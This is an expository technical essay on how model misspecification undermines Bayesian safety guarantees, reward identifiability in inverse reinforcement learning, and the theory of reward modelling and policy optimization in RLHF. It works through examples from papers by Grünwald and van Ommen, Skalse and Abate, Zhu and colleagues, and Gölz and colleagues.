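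Bayesian inference gives every hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data, and rescales the results into a *posterior*. When the truth is outside the model class, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence, but this requires technical conditions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) presents a simple regression problem in which the posterior concentrated on bad hypotheses instead.

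In one experiment, a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and y from a normal distribution with mean 0. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and its only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance at every x. The simplest model, a constant, includes the correct mean y = 0 and has substantial prior probability, but the posterior still moves to high-degree polynomials that predict badly.

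In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, which replace the powers of x with independent random inputs, the learner's squared error over the first 100 examples averaged about three times that of the best hypothesis. The learner eventually recovered, but much more slowly with 100 input variables than with 50. When the noise assumption was true, the additional variables did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that with infinitely many variables the learner would never recover. Their evidence comes only from simulations, although Grünwald and Langford had already proved a permanent failure in a more artificial classification problem.

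The explanation again involves convexity, but here of a set of probability distributions. Polynomials of degree at most 50 form a convex set of functions, but the corresponding normal distributions don't form a convex set, because averaging two with distant means gives a distribution with two humps. A Bayesian prediction is an average over hypotheses, so it can differ from all of them. In this experiment, the average predicted very little noise at x = 0, where half the data lay. This improved its log loss by more than its wrong predictions elsewhere worsened it, so the average had lower log loss than the best single hypothesis but much higher squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that this kind of failure cannot occur if the set of distributions is convex.

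They also give an example with only two hypotheses: a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. The true probability is 0.5, so the hypotheses are equally wrong, although their average is right. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior favours 0.8 by about a million to one, and more than a third of 100-toss experiments produce an imbalance at least this large towards heads or tails. Adding every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 makes the class convex and removes the problem.

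Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which slows learning. They choose the power by testing how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict new data. This worked well in their experiments. They describe the original problem as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same failure.

### Safety guarantees that need the truth in the prior

For a Bayesian agent, realizability means that the true environment has positive prior probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that even without realizability, the agent's loss is bounded relative to each of its hypotheses. If a hypothesis has prior probability 1/1000, the agent's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ln 1000, about 6.9, however much data the agent sees. But this bound only compares the agent with its own hypotheses, and a safety guarantee has to cover what happens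 in the real environment.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. It ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of these models. If a human mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, the agent lets the mentor act.

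Suppose three world-models have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and β is 0.95. The agent keeps the first two. If the second predicts that a new action would be disastrous, the agent avoids that action even if the first predicts that it is safe.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. They also prove that, for a suitable set of world-models and a high enough β, the agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't need to specify the event in advance, as long as it belongs to a chosen complexity class.

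The proofs assume that the true environment is among the world-models. As evidence arrives, the predictions of any model with positive posterior probability must then converge to the truth, or the model must lose its weight, so the top models all end up making nearly correct predictions. If the true environment is missing, the top models can all fail to predict the same danger, and no value of β will help. Cohen and Hutter suggest using a set broad enough to include every computable environment, which they say makes the assumption "innocuous", but the calculations then become intractable. Any practical approximation must restrict the set or the calculations, which makes misspecification possible again.

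*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) derives a bound on the probability that an action causes harm. Each theory τ has a posterior probability P(τ) and predicts a harm probability h(τ). The bound is h(τ′), where τ′ is the theory with the highest product P(τ)·h(τ).

For independent observations, the proof uses the fact that τ′ maximizes P(τ)·h(τ), so the true theory τ* satisfies P(τ*)·h(τ*) ≤ P(τ′)·h(τ′). With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, and then h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′). The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. Early on, the true theory might have probability 0.1 and assign harm a probability of 0.9, while a rival has probability 0.8 and assigns harm a probability of 0.2. The rival has the larger product (0.16 versus 0.09), so the bound is 0.2 when the true risk is 0.9.

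The argument also depends on the true theory having positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues note that otherwise the posterior concentrates on the theories nearest to the truth in KL divergence, but these theories may be wrong about rare harms.

For example, suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous and causes harm half the time. Theory A is right about ordinary situations but gives harm in a dangerous one a probability of only 1%. Theory B is right about dangerous situations but gives a common event a probability of 50% when the true figure is 55%. A's error adds about 0.0016 per observation to its KL divergence from the truth, and B's adds about 0.0050, so the posterior eventually concentrates on A. If the two theories start with equal probability, the harm bound in a dangerous situation is initially 50%, which is valid. After 100,000 observations it will almost certainly have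 fallen to 1%, which is too low to be valid.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, is meant to address this problem by changing what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions. Such a set might specify only that an action's average payoff is between 0.4 and 0.9. The agent chooses the action with the highest guaranteed average payoff, so it would prefer an action with a certain payoff of 0.5 to this one, which guarantees only 0.4.

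Assuming the set of probability distributions is convex does no harm here, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. For any fixed policy, adding all the averages of the set's members doesn't change the worst-case expected reward.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a class of hypotheses that describe only one recommended action in each state. Under such a hypothesis, the expected reward from this action, plus a score for the next state, is at least some number. The hypothesis doesn't restrict what any other action would do. The agent can therefore have a true hypothesis about part of the world without a complete model of the rest.

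This weakens realizability without removing it, because some set in the agent's prior must still contain the true distribution. Adding the set of all distributions would always meet this requirement, but it would guarantee almost nothing. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves bounds for repeated choices under such hypotheses. The bounds are on *regret*, which here is roughly the shortfall from what the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the right set from the start. In the example above, an agent that always takes the certain 0.5 has no regret in this sense, even if the other action yields 0.9.

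### Do very large networks contain the truth?

A standard approximation theorem only partly supports the common reply to worries about misspecification, which is that modern networks are so large that they can represent anything. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any ε above zero, some sufficiently wide ReLU network comes within ε of the function. But the required width depends on the function and on ε, and engineers fix the width before they know either.

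A network can fit its training data perfectly and still be far from the true function elsewhere. Suppose the data are 11 points on y = x², at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. A network with ten ReLU units can fit them all exactly by joining neighbouring points with straight segments. Between the points, its error is never more than 0.0025. Past x = 1 it continues along its last segment, so at x = 10 it outputs 18.1 when the true value is 100. The output of any finite ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line in each direction, so no such network stays close to x² for all x.

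A large enough network could also have fitted any 11 values at those inputs. It could therefore have reached zero training error whatever the true function was, so zero training error is not evidence that the class contains that function.

Counting weights also does not show whether the true reward lies outside the model class. Gopalan and colleagues argue that it typically does, because a language model has far fewer weights than there are pairs of prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word responses, so no real network can represent every assignment of rewards to them. But human preferences are not arbitrary, and if they follow regular patterns, a network with far fewer weights might still come close to the true reward.

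Making the network larger also addresses only one of the three failures. A larger network will fit a misunderstood human's choices more closely without correcting the misunderstanding, and Boursier and Flammarion's example shows that training can fail at any width. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, enlarging a misspecified model made its predictions worse. Their learner was Bayesian, so the result does not carry over directly to networks trained by gradient descent.

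Error on new examples is better evidence of realizability. The trained network is a member of the hypothesis class, so if its true error is below ε on some distribution of inputs, the problem is approximately realizable there with error ε. A large error does not show that the problem is unrealizable, since it could also come from poor training or too little data. For a reward model, this test usually measures agreement with human labels instead of with the true reward, and it covers only responses like those tested.

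## Whether behaviour determines a reward function

A reward model can agree with every human choice and still have the wrong reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives an extreme case in which every action has the same reward. Every action is then optimal, so this reward is consistent with anything done by a person who acts optimally. How far behaviour narrows down the reward depends on what one assumes about the person.

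### Three models of how people choose

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a next state s′. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state. The step earns a reward R(s, a, s′), and a reward that arrives t steps later counts for γ^t as much, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Most inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three behavioural models:

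- An **optimal** person takes only actions with the highest Q.
- A **Boltzmann-rational** person takes each action with probability proportional to e^(κQ(s, a)). The rationality parameter κ is positive. A person with κ near 0 chooses almost at random, and one with a very large κ is almost optimal.
- A **maximum-causal-entropy** person maximizes expected reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of their choice at each step. The probabilities again follow an exponential formula, but with a version of Q that includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. Skalse and Abate suggest that this captures some of the caution of a person who makes mistakes, such as a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections to miss.

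For a single choice between two options with no later consequences, the Boltzmann model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter κ: P(A) = σ(κ(r_A − r_B)). If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, then κ times the reward gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The gap is 1 if κ is 1, and 0.5 if κ is 2. Observing the same choice more times would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it would not separate κ from the gap.

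Realizability therefore requires both that the true reward is in the class of rewards the learner considers and that the person follows the assumed behavioural model. A good fit doesn't confirm the second condition. Here, for any κ the researcher assumes, some reward gap fits the 73% exactly.

### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that, if both conditions hold and the researcher knows κ or α, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ by a combination of two changes. They prove the same for maximum-causal-entropy behaviour.

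The first change is **potential shaping**. It picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The person cannot influence where they start, so the change gives them no reason to act differently. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

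The second change is **redistribution over next states**, which alters the rewards for an action's different outcomes without altering their average. If an action leads to x or y with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 101 and −99. The reward for an outcome that never happens can be anything.

Optimal behaviour is consistent with more reward functions. It doesn't fix the scale of the reward, and it reveals little about the value of actions the person never takes. Someone who always picks the first of three jobs might value them at 1, 0.9 and 0, or at 1, 0 and 0.9.

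| Assumed model | Constants and potential shaping | Redistribution | Scale | Gaps between worse options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| Boltzmann-rational, κ known | undetermined | undetermined | determined | determined |
| Maximum causal entropy, α known | undetermined | undetermined | determined | determined |

The ambiguity in the last two rows is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A learner with the right behavioural model and unlimited data therefore ranks all policies correctly, even if its reward is very different from the true one.

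A change of environment can make the same ambiguity harmful. Suppose a person can take a payment now or wait one step for another. The true rewards are 1 for taking the payment now, 0 for choosing to wait and 1 for the later payment. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9. Potential shaping with Φ = 10 in the waiting state and 0 elsewhere changes the reward for choosing to wait to 9 and the reward for the later payment to −9. Waiting is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, so we can't tell the two versions apart from the person's behaviour. If γ then falls to 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 under the true rewards and 4.5 under the altered ones. Taking the payment now is still worth 1 under both, so an AI system using the altered rewards would wait when it should take the payment.

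A small change in the environment can change which action the altered rewards recommend. With Φ = 20, they already recommend waiting at γ = 0.89. If the probability of x rises to 51%, the redistributed gamble, with rewards of 101 and −99, is worth 3, while its true value is still 1. The altered rewards would then favour the gamble over a safe action worth 2.

To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that ignores potential shaping, redistribution and scale. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1, its maximum, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that, for any behaviour the person shows, some pairs of rewards compatible with that behaviour have a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment. This holds for all three behavioural models and for any change in the transition model, however slight. It also holds for any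 change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

### Watching the same person in two environments

If one environment leaves too much open, a second may settle it. Cao and colleagues study maximum-causal-entropy behaviour with rewards r(s, a) that depend only on the state and the action, which leaves no room for redistribution alone. They show that the rewards compatible with a policy π are exactly

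r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state and the expectation is over the next state. The last two terms are potential shaping, averaged over next states. Counting gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 free numbers, one value of v for each state.

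Cao and colleagues' main theorem concerns two people with the same reward but different discount factors or transition models. If these differ enough, as defined by a system of linear equations, at most one reward fits both people, up to an added constant.

In the payment example with κ = 1, the log-odds of taking the money over waiting equal the reward for taking it, minus the reward for choosing to wait, minus γ times the reward for the later payment. These log-odds are 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ = 0.5. Their difference of 0.4 equals 0.4 times the later reward, so the later reward must be 1. This rules out the altered reward of −9.

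Similar environments give much weaker evidence. If the discount factors had been 0.90 and 0.89, the difference would have been only 0.01 times the later reward, and an error of 0.01 in the measured log-odds would shift the inferred reward by 1. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the result is stable only if the linear system is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution.

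In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments. A learner that can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theoretically possible. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two or three experts who act in different environments, and two experts who differ only in how they discount future rewards.

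A second environment also provides a partial check on the behavioural model. The two policies impose more equations than there are unknowns, so if the people don't behave as assumed, there may be no reward that fits both. But the check can miss errors, because if the assumed κ is wrong by the same factor in both environments, a rescaled reward still fits both policies exactly.

### When the model of the person is wrong

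Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. They call a model robust to an error if every reward that fits the person's actual behaviour under the wrong model is still equivalent to the true reward. Equivalence can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, the same ranking of all policies.

The Boltzmann model gets the optimal policies right if and only if the person takes every action with nonzero probability and their most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. This condition is mild compared with the one for getting the whole ranking right, which is that the person really is Boltzmann-rational for some positive κ. The 73% case is therefore tolerable, because assuming κ = 2 when it is 1 halves every inferred reward without changing the ranking. This error does matter in two-stage RLHF, where halving the reward has the same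 effect as doubling β, the weight of the KL penalty.

One of the two conditions can hold while the other fails. Suppose a person chooses at random a fifth of the time and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with κ = 1. If three options have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, this person picks them about 74%, 16% and 10% of the time. A researcher who assumes a pure Boltzmann model with κ = 1 infers rewards of about 2.0, 0.45 and 0. These rewards still rank the best option first, but they wrongly rank a gamble with a 30% chance of the best option and a 70% chance of the worst above the middle option. The gamble is truly worth 0.9, less than the middle option's 1. Under the inferred rewards it is worth 0.6, more than the middle option's 0.45.

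The maximum-causal-entropy model likewise recovers the full ranking if only α is wrong, but not under any other error. The optimality model is not robust to any error. A person who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model sometimes prefers a suboptimal action because it leaves more options open later, so fitting a Boltzmann model to that person can give the wrong optimal policy.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition model are the most serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models is robust to any such error, however small, except in trivial environments where actions change nothing. Even when the error in either one is small, the resulting error in the reward cannot be bounded below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1. Errors in the discount factor are a realistic worry because the standard models assume that people discount by the same factor at every step, while a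 large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

These are worst-case results, since they require only that some badly wrong reward fits the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives an idea of how common such rewards can be in a toy domain where experts share a reward but have different discount factors, which the learner doesn't know. When the learner saw only two experts, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid had a reward, unique up to a constant, that reproduced both policies, so the learner couldn't tell from the fit which pair was right. About 40% of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks, with an error above 0.5. With the full sets of experts, a reward that fitted them all existed only at the true discount factors.

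Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that making the model more accurate reduces those errors. The second finding is more encouraging than the theorems, which don't guarantee that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

One could try to learthe behavioural model together with the reward instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this cannot work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour and so includes all of the person's biases. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the person if the planner, given that reward, produces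 the person's behaviour.

Every reward is part of some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. In the 73% case, the person may noisily pursue a reward that favours A by 1, noisily avoid a reward that favours B by 1, or care about neither option and have a fixed habit of picking A 73% of the time. Unlike the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues resolve, this one can remain however many environments are observed, because the planner can change along with the reward.

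The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are nearly that simple. One combines a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that greedily takes the best immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A third reverses both parts of the second, so the person always does what they like least.
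3. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols. A sensible account of the person is therefore about as simple as one in which they want the exact opposite.

They also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine.

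The conjecture is the most disputable part, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it mostly with qualitative arguments. A person's behaviour comes from a brain with particular goals and biases, so the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might work by describing those goals and biases. The sensible account would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. That would weaken the conclusion but not refute it, because the reversed account would still be nearly as simple.

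A more technical objection is that "nearly as simple" can still allow a large difference in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If reversing the planner and the reward adds 10 bits, the sensible account starts out about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite. But the proof only limits the difference in length and doesn't show which account is shorter. That can depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible account is the shortest of all in a suitably contrived language.

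Simplicity works well in physics, where scientists could likewise split their observations into strange laws and strange starting conditions, but that success may not carry over to inferring rewards. Two physical theories that make the same predictions are interchangeable for most purposes. Here the pairs all predict the same human behaviour, but an AI system that maximizes the inferred reward will act very differently depending on which pair it adopts.

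The practical objection is that people can usually tell what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. A follow-up post, *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, grants that the theorem looks remote from practice for this reason but argues that it matters anyway. Another, *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, guesses that only a few assumptions are needed, though perhaps more than some optimists expect.

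The standard behavioural models contain such assumptions. Requiring κ to be positive excludes a person who seeks what they dislike, and the exponential formula excludes a person who ignores rewards. So the impossibility result doesn't apply to a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality, but the method depends on people's behaviour being close enough to Boltzmann-rational.

### What changes for a neural reward model

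The theorems above treat a reward as a table with a separate number for every transition, and most assume that the person's policy is known exactly. A neural reward model is trained on finite data, and training produces only one of the many rewards that fit the data.

When the reward is stored as a table, the rewards compatible with a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour form a flat convex set, like a line or a plane, so exactly one of them has the smallest sum of squares. A learner could always return that one. It might not be the true reward, but the choice wouldn't depend on chance. The functions that a fixed network architecture can represent don't form a convex set, so several compatible ones may tie for the smallest sum of squares, and which one the learner returns can then depend on the starting weights.

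Skalse and Abate show that favouring natural rewards over contrived ones during training does not help if the guarantee has to cover every possible true reward. If two different rewards produce identical data, the learner gives the same answer for both, and that answer cannot be right for both. A preference can help if the true reward is likely to be of the favoured kind, for example simple or sparse, and behaviour is enough to tell rewards of that kind apart.

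Suppose the researcher in the payment example knows that choosing to wait earns nothing and that the later payment is worth 1. Assuming a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9 gives an inferred reward of 1.05 for taking the money, instead of 1. The small error in the model now causes only a small error in the reward, because the class no longer contains the shaped alternatives.

The architecture can impose such restrictions. A network whose only inputs are the state and the action cannot represent redistribution by itself, although it can represent potential shaping averaged over next states. But a smaller class of reward functions is more likely to exclude the true reward. A very flexible network has the opposite problem, because if it can represent both the true reward and a wide range of potentials Φ, it can also represent many of the shaped rewards.

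Finite data matters most when choices are close to even. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but it takes about a million observed choices to tell either of them from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the measured policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Ruling out rewards that are close to zero doesn't prevent this, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. The mistake does little harm if the choices are close because the person is nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot if the person cares strongly and chooses very noisily.

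Part of the problem disappears for language models, because a typical reward model scores a whole response to a prompt, so there is only one step. The discount factor and the transition model play no role, and potential shaping reduces to adding the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt. The ambiguity returns when a model acts over many steps and each step has its own reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparisons between whole sequences of actions also leave the reward only partly determined. If two sequences start in the same state and run to the end, potential shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so it cannot be detected by comparing them.

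## Learning a reward model and optimizing a policy against it

Even when comparisons determine the reward, two-stage RLHF has to estimate it from finite data and then optimize a policy against the estimate. Theorists understand estimation best when the reward is linear in known features, and policy optimization best when the optimizer can adjust each response's probability directly, but a deep network meets neither condition.

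### A reward that is linear in known features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the true reward is θ*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known vector of d features of the prompt and response, and θ* is an unknown vector of d weights. For a language model, φ is usually the network without its last layer. They analyze the case where φ is fixed and only the last layer is trained.

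Let zᵢ be the features of the winning response in comparison i minus those of the losing response. The loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−θ·zᵢ)).

The predicted reward gap θ·zᵢ is linear in θ, and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the gap, so L is convex in θ. The proof also needs a lower bound on the curvature of L. In any direction v, the curvature is the average of p(1 − p)(v·zᵢ)², where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. If no gap is larger than M in absolute value, then p(1 − p) is at least γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)).

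With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ then satisfy

√((1/n) Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ*)·zᵢ)²) ≤ (C/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

for some constant C. The left side is the norm set by the data. It is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps, averaged over the pairs that people compared. The bound halves with four times as many comparisons, but it is weak when gaps are large. For M = 2, γ is about 0.1, and for M = 10 it is about 0.00005. A response that leads by 10 wins practically every comparison, so its wins reveal little about the size of the lead.

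The proof has three steps:

1. The fitted weights have a loss no higher than that of θ*. This requires θ* to be among the candidates and the optimizer to find the minimum.
2. The gradient at θ* averages to zero, so on n comparisons it is only of order √(d/n). This requires the Bradley–Terry model to be true.
3. The loss curves upwards, so with such a small gradient at θ*, any weights far from θ* would have a higher loss than θ*. The fitted weights must therefore be close to θ*.

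### Coverage and pessimism

*Coverage* is how well the training data represent the responses that the trained policy will produce. The bound guarantees little about responses unlike those that people compared. Zhu and colleagues show the consequence in an example with four responses, where the true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
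|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

People compare P with Q n − 1 times, which measures only the weight of feature 2. They compare Q with R once, which gives the only evidence about feature 1. Q is worse than R but wins that comparison 27% of the time. When Q wins, the fitted weight of feature 1 is positive, and a policy that takes the highest-scoring response chooses P or Q, whose rewards are at least 1 lower than that of S. The expected loss in reward stays above 0.1 however large n is. The error bound does not reveal this problem because the single comparison between Q and R makes up only 1/n of the average.

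A *pessimistic* policy scores each response by the lowest reward plausible given the data. P and Q get low scores because one comparison leaves the weight of feature 1 very uncertain. S differs from R only in feature 2, whose weight can be estimated well from the other comparisons. With enough data, the pessimistic policy chooses S, even though S was never compared with anything.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss in reward from pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the data cover the best policy. The data need not cover bad policies because, with high probability, a policy's pessimistic score never exceeds its true reward. If the data cover the best policy, its score is also close to its true reward.

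They suggest that this also justifies the KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But the penalty is only a rough substitute, because it depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy, not on how uncertain its reward is.

### When the network also learns the features

If training also changes the features, the reward gap is no longer linear in the weights, and the loss is no longer convex in them. One example is a reward gap equal to the product of two trained weights, a·w.

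This breaks the third step of the proof. The curvature of the loss gains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function, and this term can be negative. The first step is also no longer justified, because gradient descent may not find the minimum. The true weights still minimize the expected loss, but other weights may too.

Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards with bounded first and second derivatives, but the new bound contains an error term that does not shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove it. They also note that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network.

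Bounding the error of the learned function instead of its weights can avoid some of these problems. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this for ReLU networks. It assumes that the true reward is smooth, but not that the network class contains it. Its bound adds an approximation error to a sampling error, and it uses the convexity of the loss in the reward gap, which holds for any architecture.

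The guaranteed rate can be very slow. For a reward with bounded second derivatives and 10 input dimensions, the bound on regret (the reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward scores highest) falls as N^(−1/21) for N comparisons. Halving the bound takes about two million times as many comparisons. If the best response nearly always beats the others by a clear margin, the rate approaches N^(−1/7), and halving the bound takes 128 times as many. The theorem also defines the learned reward as the exact maximizer of the likelihood over the network class, so it doesn't show that training finds this reward.

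Recent theory still often assumes a linear reward. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study policy training with access to the true reward on the training prompts. They assume this reward is linear in fixed features and the policy has the matching form, so the policy class contains the optimal policy. Under a coverage condition, every point where the training objective's gradient vanishes has the same value, so training cannot get stuck at a worse one. For n prompts and T steps of gradient ascent, they bound the shortfall from the optimum by terms of order n^(−1/2) and T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms.

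Unlike the results of Luo and colleagues, these results address optimization, but they depend on the features being fixed. When prompts don't cover every feature direction, Li and colleagues also assume that the feature vectors of a prompt's possible responses are linearly independent. A prompt can then have no more possible responses than there are features, but a language model has thousands of features and far more possible responses.

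### Annotators who disagree

The linear guarantee also assumes that one reward function describes everyone's choices. Suppose 40% of annotators have a reward gap of +5 in favour of response A over response B, and the other 60% have a gap of −2. The average gap is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = +0.8, so A is better on average. If every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins

0.4·σ(5) + 0.6·σ(−2) = 0.4 × 0.993 + 0.6 × 0.119 ≈ 47%

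of comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these data gives A a gap of log(0.47/0.53), or about −0.12, and so prefers B.

This happens because the logistic function is curved. A gap of 5 already gives A a 99% chance of winning, so a stronger preference can barely raise A's share of wins. If all the gaps were ten times smaller, at +0.5 and −0.2, the function would be nearly straight over this range. A would win about 52% of comparisons, and the fitted model would give A the higher reward.

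Whether preferring B is a mistake depends on the goal. Most annotators prefer B, so the fit is right if the goal is to satisfy a majority. Averaging rewards assumes that strengths of preference can be compared between people.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge alignment methods by the average utility they achieve. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(κ(u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where κ is the rationality parameter.

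Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Let κ = 5, and suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A then wins about 50% of its comparisons, and so does every other response. The average utility of A is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08, but the data contain almost no sign of this difference. Gölz and colleagues prove that with many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

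(κ/2)·(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

which is about 2.5 for κ = 5 and 5 for κ = 10.

RLHF can do worse than this. Its distortion is at most the square of the expression above when KL divergence is unlimited, but can grow exponentially in κ when it is limited. The paper's example combines a misspecified model with poor coverage. Annotators see response C in nearly every comparison, and no single reward function matches the win rates of all three pairs. The fitted reward function therefore matches the comparisons with C more closely and gets the rare comparison between A and B wrong. The reference policy almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps it rare, so the trained policy's output depends mainly on the wrong ranking of A and B.

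*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the reward model with a game between policies, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion. Their proof requires the permitted policies to form a closed convex set. All distributions within a KL limit form such a set, but the policies that a fixed network can represent don't necessarily form one.

### Concave in the probabilities, not in the weights

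Even with a correct reward model, the second stage can be hard to optimize. Its KL-penalized objective has hidden convexity, meaning that for each prompt it is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, with a single maximum, but not concave in the weights.

Language models compute these probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to a score. A *tabular* softmax policy has a separate adjustable score for every response, so it can represent any distribution that gives every response a positive probability. The objective is still not concave in the scores.

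Two responses are enough to show this. Let their rewards be 1 and 0, let the reference policy choose each half the time, and let β = 0.1. If θ is the better response's score minus the worse one's, the better response has probability p = σ(θ). The slope of the objective is 1 − 0.1θ with respect to p, but

p(1 − p)(1 − 0.1θ)

with respect to θ. The maximum is at θ = 10. At θ = −10, the slope with respect to p is 2, while the slope with respect to θ is only 0.00009. It rises to 0.25 at θ = 0. The slope of a concave function never rises, so the objective is not concave in θ.

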